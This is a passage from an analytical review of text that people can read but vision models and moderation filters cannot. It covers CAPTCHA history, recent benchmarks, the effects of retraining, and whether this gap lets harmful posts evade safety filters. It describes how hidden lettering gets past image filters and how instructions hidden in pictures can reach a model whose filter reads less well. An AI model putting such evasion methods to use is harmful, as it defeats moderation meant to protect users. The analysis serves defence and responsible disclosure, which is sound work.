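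Vohra and Xu needed only 20 codes for each combination of letter height and picture width because they also pooled results. They estimated their 50% thresholds from results at ten heights, so no single combination had to be conclusive on its own.

### Human performance as a pass mark

A map describes a filter's weaknesses, but an operator also needs a rule for deciding whether the filter is good enough. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change to an image that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect a machine's either. They were thinking of safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars, and tested the idea on recognizing cars in photographs:

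1. Software altered the photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness, over a continuous range of strengths.
2. It rated each change from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the change is invisible or improves the picture. The rating is one minus a standard measure of how much of the original's visual information survives.
3. About 2,000 people recruited online saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and answered whether there was a car. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph.
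4. The researchers grouped the pictures by rating and used a statistical test to find where human accuracy dropped below its level on the originals. For frost, this happened at 0.84.
5. A model passes if its accuracy on frosted pictures rated up to 0.84 is at least as high as on the originals, with 95% confidence.

A second requirement compares the model's answers before and after the change, whether or not they are right. It needs no correct labels, so an operator could run it on ordinary uploads. Its limit for frost is 0.91.

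None of the 13 models passed with 95% confidence, but that overstates how badly they did. With frost, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.57% to 99.07%. The test requires proof that accuracy didn't fall at all, so a model that was equally accurate on both sets would pass only about 5% of the time. Allowing a small drop, such as one percentage point, would make the test more practical. Some failures were larger. Accuracy for one model trained on small, low-resolution pictures fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

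The human limits depend on the type of image. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on low-resolution ones, and Hu and colleagues say that limits measured on one kind of image can't be reused for another. A limit measured on cars would be even less useful for lettering. A small human study may also fail to detect a real drop in people's accuracy, which makes them seem more tolerant than they are and makes the test unfairly hard for the machine.

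A version for text could require the filter to read a fixed minimum share of the words wherever people can read at least 90% of them. People should have as much time as they need, because a viewing time of a fifth of a second suits driving better than reading a post. The test should also check each part of the tolerated range separately. Hu and colleagues average accuracy over the whole range, so a filter that reads everything except one narrow band of letter sizes could still score well.

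### What a published map should leave out

A detailed map of a working filter's blind spots would help other developers test for the same faults, but it would also give anyone who wants to post harmful text a list of settings to try. Human reading curves can be public, since they describe people and vision scientists have published such curves for decades. The risk comes from publishing a filter's name together with the exact conditions in which it fails and the pictures or software that reproduce them.

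An operator could publish the method, the human results, the number of trials and, with its uncertainty, the share of tested conditions in which people could read the text but the filter could not. That would be enough for outsiders to judge how serious the problem is and whether it shrinks between versions. The operator could share the exact boundaries, the test pictures and the code that makes them privately with the filter's developer and an independent auditor. After a fix, the operator can release more detail, provided that a new test confirms the fix and that other filters don't share the weakness.

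Withholding results prevents other researchers from checking the map, and an operator may be tempted to keep embarrassing results secret indefinitely. Setting a fixed date to review the decision would limit this. Secrecy also offers less protection for a public model such as GPT-5, which anyone can test with a few hundred pictures. It is more useful for a private filter, because outsiders can observe its decisions only by posting images and risking a ban.

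Uppur and colleagues reported accuracy for every combination of corruption and severity and named both models. That seems reasonable for CAPTCHAs, which are meant to keep programs out, since the corruptions come from a public software library and no condition met the zone rule. Publishing the same table for a filter that screens threats would call for more caution, particularly if some conditions met the rule.

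## Whether the gaps last: CAPTCHAs and retraining

A list of a filter's weaknesses describes one version of one model. CAPTCHAs offer a longer record of how such weaknesses change. Since 1997, their designers have looked for text that people can read and programs can't. That year, Andrei Broder and colleagues built a test for the search engine AltaVista that showed anyone submitting a web address a row of letters in mixed typefaces and asked them to type it out. Baird and Popat (2002) report in *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* that Broder said the test cut spam submissions by more than 95%.

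### PessimalPrint and BaffleText

*PessimalPrint* (Baird, Coates and Fateman, 2003) describes a CAPTCHA, first presented in 2001, that imitates bad printing. Software takes a common English word and simulates blur, speckle, low resolution and other damage from printing and scanning. Baird and Popat report that, for a range of settings, ten graduate students always read the word and three commercial OCR programs never did.

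Baird and colleagues predicted that such print would "defy automated attack for many years", because OCR had improved slowly for decades. Baird and Popat also thought the gap between human and machine reading was wide and closing slowly. They thought versatility, the ability to cope with many kinds of image, was the hardest thing for a machine to achieve. They asked exactly where the limits of human and machine reading were, and pointed CAPTCHA designers to vision research, including the 1985 study of blurred text by Legge, Pelli and colleagues.

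Some CAPTCHAs of the time had already failed. Yahoo used one called EZ-Gimpy, which showed a single distorted English word. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that got 83% of these right, partly by relying on a list of words. Baird and Luk's *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs* presents BaffleText, a test that removes this help by using invented words. Words such as "emperly" and "privally" look enough like English to seem familiar but aren't in the dictionary. BaffleText then adds or removes ink in random circles, squares and ellipses, which breaks letters apart or joins them.

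BaffleText's designers had also found a measure of image complexity that rose with people's errors and difficulty ratings. A public website collected more answers, ratings and response times. Its pictures ranged from some that many OCR programs could read to some that most people would get wrong, and the useful ones were in between. Mori and Malik's program failed on BaffleText. Baird and Luk believed that BaffleText had the strongest defences of any known CAPTCHA, and they invited other researchers to attack it.

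### Programs overtake people on single letters

The prediction about degraded print soon looked doubtful. Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, found in 2004 that most CAPTCHAs in use only required a program to recognize characters, which machine learning did easily. ("Human interaction proof" is another name for such tests.)

A year later, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues compared programs with people directly in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005). They distorted single capital letters and digits in seven ways, including warping them and drawing arcs across them, and strengthened each distortion in steps. For each test they trained a neural network on 90,000 characters. Forty-four employees of a software company typed characters from the same tests, with no time limit.

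The networks did as well as people or better in all seven tests. When small ripples distorted the strokes, people read well up to a strength of 40 and poorly from 60 upward. The network still scored above 99.5% at 60 and above 96% at 80, so it could read text that was too distorted for people to read reliably.

The study compared trained networks with untrained people. The researchers had trained each network on exactly the distortion used in its test and had already isolated each character. They note that ordinary OCR software still failed quickly on warped or cluttered characters. The same lettering could therefore be unreadable for a general program but easy for one trained on it. Chellapilla and colleagues didn't test PessimalPrint.

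They concluded that designers could now rely only on the difficulty of segmentation, which means working out where one letter ends and the next begins. The same team's *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005) describes an arms race in which CAPTCHAs were getting harder for users while attackers got better at solving them. Crowded and overlapping letters didn't protect text CAPTCHAs for long either. By 2014, automated tools could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy.

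### Text CAPTCHAs in 2026

General-purpose models can now solve text CAPTCHAs without special training for each test. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents (models that operate a web page by clicking and typing) on ten families of CAPTCHA. Copying text was the easiest, with an average success rate of 85%, compared with 56% for fitting a jigsaw piece into place and 21% for clicking icons in a given order. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every text test, and Grok-4 passed 97.75%.

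The other three agents scored lower on text, with MiniMax-M2.7 at 82.5%, Qwen-Max at 55.75% and GLM-5V at 42.25%. These scores don't measure reading alone, because an agent also has to find the right part of the page and submit its answer. GLM-5V's score rose to 77.75% when Song and colleagues surrounded the test with distracting content, which can't have made the letters easier to read.

CAPTCHA designers can fall back on checking how a visitor behaves. When Song and colleagues also required a plausible record of clicks and drags, Claude Opus 4.6's average on eight families without text fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. An image filter can't check behavior because it receives only a finished picture.

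Researchers still propose new CAPTCHAs based on reading, such as the moving text and hidden words described earlier. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) tried large letters and digits built out of typed characters, which the ASCII art studies by Jia and colleagues and *GestaltBench* didn't cover. Chong used software to generate 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 styles, then gave them to five models as images. No model got more than 0.16% of the strings completely right.

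Scoring by exact match makes this gap look wider than it is. Gemini 3 Flash's answers were on average 55% similar to the correct string. If that means it read 55% of the characters correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get a whole 11-character string right only about once in 700 attempts.

Chong did not measure human accuracy, so it is also unproven that people would meet the 90% cut-off. Chong expects training to solve the problem eventually and gives no reason why ASCII letters should be fundamentally hard for a vision model.

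### The Turing Eye Test

In *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what retraining can do. Their Turing Eye Test has 150 pictures of words hidden in scenes, 150 of curved characters drawn in three dimensions, 150 of characters made of coloured dots, and 40 of Chinese phrases fused into complex characters. With one attempt per picture, fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored zero on the first three tasks, and none got more than one of the 40 fused phrases right. With 32 attempts per picture, no model solved more than 5% of any task.

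Later models did little better. The *Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* project page adds results for GPT-5, which read 3.3% of the dotted characters in one attempt and 16% at least once in 32 attempts. It still scored at or near zero on the other tasks.

Gao and colleagues describe the pictures in the Turing Eye Test as easy for people, but their main results include no human scores. People misread many of the fused idioms in *GestaltBench*, so they may also misread some of the Turing Eye Test pictures.

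Showing three solved examples to three models hardly helped. With one attempt, the largest gain was Gemini's on fused phrases, from one correct answer to three. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each of three tasks, changing different parts of the model. They left out the fused phrases because suitable training data was hard to make. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in one attempt. The adapter is the part that converts the vision encoder's output for the language model.

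| Part trained | Hidden words | 3D characters | Dotted characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language part | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Adapter | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Vision encoder | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Vision encoder and adapter | 82.0 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Whole model | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

The model could not read any of the pictures until its vision encoder was changed, after which it read most of them. This matches the results for ASCII drawings and for SquintBench. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports something similar for naming the type of distortion in a picture, a task that involves no reading. Training the encoder and adapter was enough for a large improvement.

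These results are strong evidence that training can close a known gap, but they are no evidence about the next one, because Gao and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same kind of picture. They don't report whether the model that learned to read dots also got better at reading hidden words.

### Does training carry over?

Robert Geirhos and colleagues studied this question with photographs of objects in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but did badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white, did little to help networks recognize images with another kind of random noise, although the two look similar to people. If lettering works the same way, an operator would have to retrain a filter for every new way of drawing letters.

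Newer models are trained on far more kinds of pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that pictures from the web already include blur, noise and compression damage. Models trained on such pictures do well on older tests of these distortions, but this may only be because their training data included the same distortions.

The researchers therefore invented six distortions that are rare on the web. One replaces small tiles of a photograph with other pictures of similar colour, and another covers the photograph with geometric shapes. Nineteen people in a laboratory and 58 vision models sorted the distorted images into 16 categories. The best models matched or beat the best people, but the test was still hard for many other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

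So a model can now sometimes match people on a distortion without being trained on it. But Li, Klein and colleagues deliberately included distortions that are hard for people, so their test is poorly suited to finding the cases where people do best. They also tested objects rather than letters, and a model can recognize a dog by many features, while a single stroke may separate one letter from another.

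The evidence on hidden lettering is less encouraging. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid letters, digits and Chinese characters in generated scenes and in patterns such as stripes and random noise. Ten people read at least 99% of the characters in both. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 3% to 5% of those in scenes and 1% to 29% of those in patterns. The models read at least 87% of the characters on a plain white background, so what they had learned from ordinary text carried over poorly to hidden text.

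Other results described earlier are mixed. The network that Liu and colleagues trained to recover hidden shapes almost stopped working on pictures from an unfamiliar generator. Hawkeye beat GPT-6 Astra on the kind of filmed text it was trained on, but not on still photos. But the extra tokens that Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues trained on hybrid images also worked for objects missing from the training images.

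Changing the picture before the model receives it may generalize better than retraining. Tu and colleagues gave the model several versions of each picture, shrunk and stripped of fine detail to different degrees. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 3.8% to 77.2% on scenes and from 16.7% to 87.3% on patterns, without any training. The method can be used without knowing what the picture hides, but it works only when the hidden text is coarser than what surrounds it. It can't separate fused characters, for example.

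### Do gaps close, or do new ones replace them?

For still pictures, most gaps between people and models close soon after someone trains a model on them. Training made most of the hidden words, 3D characters and dotted characters in the Turing Eye Test readable to models, though the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on dotted pictures in *ChromouVQA* still recognized only about half of the figures. Moving text is the clear exception so far, since the two models that Upadhyay and colleagues trained still read none of it.

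But the developer of a commercial model has to do the training, and that may take much longer than an experiment. Gao and colleagues showed in 2025 that training can teach models to read hidden words. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra still missed most of the hidden text in SquintBench. Either OpenAI had not trained the model on such pictures or the training had not carried over to those in SquintBench, and the public results don't show which.

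Machines may also have learned to solve CAPTCHAs faster than they will close other gaps. Attackers could make money by solving them, and the websites kept supplying new examples to practise on. Hidden lettering in ordinary posts is rarer, and a filter that misses it produces no record of the failure. An operator can generate training pictures, as Gao and colleagues did, but first has to know what kind of pictures to generate.

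The other conclusion is that new gaps will keep appearing. Researchers have kept finding them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they looked for pictures that models fail on, and SquintBench consists of cases that had already caused trouble. A growing number of such tests may mean only that more people are looking. Some of the gaps aren't new either, since models presumably failed on ASCII lettering long before Chong tested them on it.

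The kind of text that causes failures has changed, though. In 2001, ordinary damage from printing and scanning was enough to stop commercial OCR. In 2026, none of the corruptions that Uppur and colleagues applied to CAPTCHAs produced a human-only zone for their two models together. Most of the remaining candidates require the reader to work out which marks belong together, or to ignore fine detail and see a coarser shape. The first task is close to the segmentation problem that Chellapilla and colleagues identified in 2005. Programs learned to separate the letters in CAPTCHAs, but the same general weakness has reappeared with fused characters and coloured dots.

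The evidence therefore fits a mixture of the two conclusions. Particular gaps can close quickly, while the broader difficulty with grouping has lasted for two decades. For an operator, the number of gaps open at any time matters more than whether new ones ever stop appearing. In the long run, if both rates are steady,

open gaps = new gaps per year × average years each stays open

If researchers find four new gaps a year and each stays open for 18 months, about six are open at a time. If developers close each gap after three months instead, about one is open at a time, even though researchers find new gaps just as often.

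### Data that would decide it

Nobody has good estimates of either number. To measure how long gaps last, researchers could keep a private set of pictures that people read correctly at least 90% of the time, and test every new version of the main models on it. The set has to be private because models may be trained on published pictures and memorize the answers.

An estimate of how long gaps last has to include those that are still open. Suppose three gaps closed after 6, 12 and 18 months, and three more were still open after 24 months. The closed gaps lasted 12 months on average, but the average for all six is at least 18 months.

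Another experiment would measure how well training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of lettering. Researchers could train a model on every known kind of difficult lettering except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each kind. If the model read most of the unfamiliar lettering, broad training could close gaps that nobody has found yet. If it read almost none, developers would have to deal with each gap separately. Gao and colleagues could start by testing each of their three existing models on the two tasks it wasn't trained on.

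How often new gaps appear is harder to measure, because it depends on how hard people look. A fair comparison would give a team the same time and budget to test each new generation of models, and count how many kinds of lettering the team tries before finding one that people can read and the model can't. If that number kept rising, gaps would be getting rarer, but if it stayed about the same, retraining would only be replacing old gaps with new ones.

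## Can safety filters be evaded systematically this way?

Every filter misses some pictures. Evasion is systematic only if one way of writing gets past a filter most of the time, stays easy for people to read, and keeps working without anyone testing each picture. The argument that human-only zones make this possible has six premises:

1. Human-only zones exist.
2. Different models share them.
3. The filters in use have the same weakness as the models that researchers tested.
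4. The sender wants a person to read the message.
5. The filter passes the picture because it failed to read the text.
6. The defender can't close the zone cheaply.

All six must hold for the same kind of text and the same filter. They probably do in some cases, such as harmful words posted on a platform whose filter checks each picture only once. The argument is much weaker for filters in general, because some miss harmful text for reasons unrelated to reading, and the best-documented zone is also one of the easiest to shrink.

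### Do the zones exist, and do models share them?

Vision models clearly cannot read a few kinds of text that people can, including the shaded phrases in DecoyBench, the characters that Tu and colleagues hid in scenes, and moving text played at a high enough frame rate.

Researchers made all of those pictures, but Peng and colleagues describe the same problem in a working moderation service. Users had put web addresses, contact details and slogans into the coarse structure of pictures, where people could read them but the reviewing model detected no text. The first premise is true, but only for a few known kinds of text.

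Outsiders usually can't test a private filter, so it matters whether different models fail on the same pictures. A picture that defeats one public model threatens other services only if their filters fail on it too. Average scores can be misleading here, since two models that each miss half of a set may miss the same half or opposite halves. But the DecoyBench scores are so low that the models must have failed on mostly the same pictures. If each of six models read at most 1% of the shaded phrases, together they read at most 6%, so at least 94% of the pictures defeated all six. However, İncidelen and colleagues tested only general-purpose VLMs, not OCR programs or moderation classifiers.

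Models differ more on other kinds of text. In *GestaltBench*, some models read many of the phrases with hidden strokes while others read none, and on SquintBench a smaller copy helped Qwen but not GPT-6 Astra. The second premise is therefore well supported for soft shading behind sharp outlines but doubtful for broken or dotted letters.

### What deployed filters cover

Moderation services publish lists of what they check, and some of these lists leave out harmful words in pictures. OpenAI's developer guide lists 13 categories for its free moderation model. Seven of them, including hate, harassment and advice on committing crimes, work only on typed text. If a developer sends only a picture, the model returns a score of 0 for those seven, even if the picture clearly spells out a slur.

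Google Cloud's image classifier has no category for hate. AWS lists hate symbols among the things its image service detects, but recognizing a symbol is a different task from reading a sentence. Microsoft's combined image and text service does cover hate, but it reads the words in a picture only if the developer's request turns on OCR, and it limits how much text it takes from each picture.

An operator can fill such a gap by running OCR first and sending the transcript to the moderation model as typed text. Text that people can read and models cannot then becomes relevant again.

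In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested moderation classifiers and VLMs on images with hidden hateful content, and even the best detected less than 25% of the images. Several of the classifiers also missed the same messages when they were shown openly, and none of the four commercial ones flagged more than 22% of the openly displayed phrases or 44% of the symbols. These classifiers' low scores on hidden content are therefore poor evidence that they couldn't read it.

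Email spammers were moving words into pictures to get past filters long before vision models. In the mid-2000s, many put their advertisements into attached images because filters mainly scored typed words. Filter makers added OCR, and spammers responded by distorting the letters and adding speckle. Filter makers then relied more on evidence that distortion doesn't remove, such as the sending computer's record and near-identical pictures arriving in many inboxes. Image spam peaked around the start of 2007 and soon became much rarer. Better filters were probably only part of the reason, since US regulators also suspended trading in some of the shares that spammers were promoting.

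For a time, spammers systematically evaded filters with pictures of text, and it worked at a very large scale. The web addresses and contact details that Peng and colleagues found suggest a similar commercial motive today. But the spammers had to send huge numbers of messages, which gave defenders something to detect besides the lettering.

The third premise is therefore only partly right. Many deployed filters are weak on text in pictures, but some were never set up to judge it, so a sender needs no special lettering to evade them. For filters that do read text, the moderation service Peng and colleagues studied is good evidence that the weakness occurs in practice. There is little public evidence about other filters of this kind.

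### Who is supposed to read the message

Threats, slogans and advertisements in social media posts are meant for people to read. Text in a human-only zone suits that purpose because people can read it and the filter can't. For posts like these, the fourth premise is true almost by definition.

Other harmful text is meant for a model. Someone might give a chat service a picture that contains instructions, hoping that the model will follow them. If neither the filter nor the model can read the instructions, they have no effect, and if both can, the filter has a chance to block them. The service is exposed only when the filter reads less well than the model, whether or not people can read the text.

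Such a mismatch is possible because services often use a smaller or older model as the filter. OpenAI announced a moderation model based on GPT-4o in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. The current developer guide shows a model with the same name checking requests to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so the moderation model may no longer be based on GPT-4o. The size of any mismatch is therefore unknown.

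Two copies of the same model can also read different text in the same picture. If the filter gets only a shrunken version while the main model can crop and enlarge the original, the main model will read small print that the filter misses. The operator can avoid this by giving both the same views of the picture, or by having the main model transcribe the text and sending the transcript to the filter.

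If a filter misses a harmful request, the operator may still catch it by checking the model's reply. OpenAI's service can score both. A harmful reply to a hidden instruction is ordinary typed text, so the filter can judge it without reading the picture. The check also covers the inputs that the model passes to outside tools, when those inputs are part of the conversation. The check runs after the model has generated its reply, so the developer has to wait for the result before showing the reply or acting on it.

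The fourth premise therefore holds for posts that people read. For text aimed at a model, an operator should compare what the filter can read with what the model behind it can read, rather than measure how much text only people can read.

### When the model sees the hazard and still gets it wrong

Some failures that look like poor reading are failures of judgement. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, made 60 pairs of pictures that differ in one small region. In one pair, a traffic light is green in one picture and red in the other, and the user asks whether it is safe to cross. Three VLMs had to answer "Yes" if the picture and request were safe together and "No" if they weren't. The researchers also asked about the changed detail directly, such as whether the light was red.

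The models judged 78 of the 180 unsafe cases as safe. In 61 of those, they correctly answered the direct question about the unsafe picture. Of two newer models, Gemma-4-26B did so in 25 of 32 cases and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 22 of 24.

A direct question tells the model what to look for, so a model that answers correctly can see the hazard but may not take it into account when judging safety. Measurements inside the three models support this distinction. When a model could see the hazard but missed it when judging safety, the hazard affected its processing of the words after the picture only 9% to 20% as strongly as in correctly judged cases. When the question was about the hazard itself, the effect was 75% to 85% as strong as in those cases.

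Strengthening the models' attention to the most relevant parts of the picture recovered 32 of 59 such hazards. This requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a filter through the web can't do it. Asking for a description or transcript before the verdict might help for a similar reason, but the study didn't test that.

*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test of chat answers. Eleven VLMs responded to 1,181 combinations of a picture and a request, and separately reported the evidence relevant to safety. In 16.2% of 12,459 records, the model mostly identified the right evidence but gave the wrong kind of answer. Complete failures made up 12.6%. Models scored about 71 out of 100 for identifying the relevant text and parts of the picture, but 43.6 for explaining how the two combined to create a risk.

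The study also found that in 29.8% of the records, the model made the correct decision but missed or misidentified important evidence. A filter may therefore block a harmful picture without reading its text, perhaps because something else in the picture looked suspicious. GPT-5.4 scored the records, and in a check of 200 of them, its scores matched those of human judges on 92.5% of decisions and 84.3% of evidence ratings.

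*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs directly on moderation rules. It broke public policies into 93 small rules and used 2,166 test cases. Real policies have exceptions, so a platform may restrict a picture of an injury shared for shock but treat it differently in a news report. The table compares the best model on each task with two trained experts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

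| Task | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules apply to a case | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Work out how the rules affect each other | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognize when more context is needed | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Judge one case correctly in every context | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The second task uses only the written policy, without images, so poor vision can't explain the low scores. LLaVAGuard, a model trained specifically for safety, had the highest score for identifying rules about visible content, 83.7, but scored 4.7 on how rules affect each other. Giving models the relevant rules in a structured form didn't solve the problem either. It raised scores for recognizing when more context is needed by at most 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell slightly.

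A study of hand gestures shows even more clearly that a model can identify what an image shows and still misjudge it, though the study uses older models and isn't about moderation. In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) asked models to name a gesture and choose the right safety response for a setting such as a building site or a hospital ward. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Replacing the picture with the gesture's name improved the models' scores by at most 3.2 points.

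None of these studies used hard-to-read lettering. They show that good perception isn't enough for a good verdict, but a filter obviously can't judge words it never read. GPT-4o illustrates this in the tests by Qu and colleagues. It flagged every hateful message that was shown openly, so its failures on the hidden versions came from not seeing the message. A rough calculation brings the two problems together:

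share blocked = share of texts read × share of those judged harmful

Suppose a filter can read 1% of some harmful text and correctly flags 60% of what it reads. It blocks 0.6% of the text, not counting pictures it blocks for other reasons. If it could read 90%, it would block 54%, and nearly half of the harmful text would still get through.

The fifth premise is mostly true of slurs and explicit threats, which are harmful wherever they appear. It is much less reliable when the harm depends on the rest of the image or on the sender's purpose.

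### What it costs to close a zone

The main defences help with different kinds of text, and their costs vary widely. The table uses figures from earlier sections where they exist.

| Defence | What it helps with | Extra cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller copies | Coarse letters behind fine detail | 22% more tokens for one 40-pixel copy of a 512-pixel picture | 10.5% of ordinary photos in one test |
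| Tiles | Small print | Four or more extra views per picture | Rise with each tile |
| A second reader | Text that only one program misses | Up to a full second check per picture | Rise if either program can block, fall if both must agree |
| Human review | Any text in the zone | Paid time and a delay | Fewer, but people also misapply rules |
| Account signals | Senders who post repeatedly | Little per picture | Can affect innocent users |

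Shrinking the image is the least computationally demanding way to recover text hidden in coarse shading, though there can be practical obstacles. Microsoft's service, for instance, rejects pictures smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, so an operator would have to enlarge a 40-pixel copy before sending it.

Tiles recover a lot of small detail but multiply the chances of a false alarm. If each view has probability p of causing one, and the errors are independent, then

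chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of views. With p at 1%, four tiles and an overview give a 4.9% chance of a false alarm for each harmless picture. Nine tiles and an overview give 9.6%.

A second program for reading text in images is most useful if it works differently from the first. Adding another VLM that receives the same image would help little with the shaded phrases in DecoyBench. The second program could instead be a VLM that receives a smaller copy of the image, or software built for a particular kind of text.

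Retraining can remove the need for extra views. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to read coarse text from the original picture alone. During training, an unchanged copy of the model received the picture, a smaller version of it and the correct transcript. The model being trained received only the original picture and learned to match the copy's probabilities for each next piece of text. Its SquintBench score rose from 26.5 to 88.6.

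The model learned to read hidden text from synthetic pictures, and the skill carried over to SquintBench, whose pictures came from a real service. It also improved from 1.8% to 44.6% on HC-Bench, above the scores of two human readers. Its score on a document-reading test fell from 95.9 to 93.0. Ordinary training on correct transcripts gave a lower hidden-text score, 72.5, and cut the document score to 64.7. Carelessly training a filter to read hidden text could therefore make it worse at reading normal documents, which are far more common.

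Making a filter stricter also catches more unsafe pictures, but it blocks more harmless ones. Of the three models Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested, Gemma-3 missed the fewest unsafe pictures (15 of 60) but judged 22 of the 60 safe ones unsafe. InternVL3 wrongly rejected only 8 safe pictures but missed 39 unsafe ones. Among the models Li and Liu tested, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the fewest unsafe answers, and 29.6% of its records were cases of excessive caution.

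### Why rare text makes false alarms expensive

Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when harmful text is rare. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures a day, and 100 of them contain harmful words in coarse shading. An extra check on a smaller copy of each picture catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pictures, or 9,999. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published the real frequency.

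share of flags that are right = 80 ÷ (80 + 9,999) = 0.8%

Only about one flag in 126 is correct. If a reviewer needs 10 seconds per picture, checking all the flags takes 28 hours of work a day. At the table's false-alarm rate of 10.5%, it would take about 292 hours a day, though a filter that reacts only to harmful words should raise fewer false alarms.

Suppose a second program reads the flagged pictures, and the operator keeps only those in which it also finds harmful words. If it confirms 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones, 72 real cases and 200 false ones remain. About one flag in four is then right, and review takes 45 minutes. However, the filter misses eight more harmful pictures than it did without the second program. The second program has to read only about 1% of all uploads, so even a slow and expensive model is practical at this stage.

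Human reviewers can read anything in a human-only zone, but they make mistakes too. The experts in the tests by Lu and colleagues scored between 84 and 92. Reviewers also see only the pictures that reach them, and a filter will not send them a picture because of text it failed to detect. Reports from users can fill part of this gap, because users can read the text. This works for a threat or a scam, but less well for a slogan that circulates among people who agree with it.

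### What an account reveals

Someone who evades a filter systematically has to keep posting pictures, and each one could be caught. If the filter has a 5% chance of catching each picture, independently of the others, the chance that it catches at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

Acting on a single flag would be unfair to other users. If the filter wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000, about 5% of people who post 50 harmless pictures will be flagged at least once. Requiring two flags lowers this to about 0.1% and still catches 72% of the repeat senders. The real share of senders caught could be much lower, because a filter that misses one picture in a certain style will probably miss the next one too. Senders can also open new accounts. OpenAI's guide suggests human review and action against accounts that submit flagged content, and it advises developers to treat the scores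 as signals rather than automatic decisions.

The sixth premise is therefore false for much of the lettering in coarse shading, because retraining the model or giving it a small copy of the image recovers a large share of that text with modest resources. The premise is closer to true for moving text and fused characters, which have no reliable remedy yet. A defence aimed at a particular kind of lettering can't help until someone discovers that kind, and the history of CAPTCHAs suggests that people will keep discovering new ones.

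Account signals don't depend on recognizing the lettering in every picture, so they are useful against kinds of lettering that nobody has studied yet. They do little against someone who needs to get only one picture through, such as a person sending a threat to a former partner. In that case, the first warning may come from the recipient.
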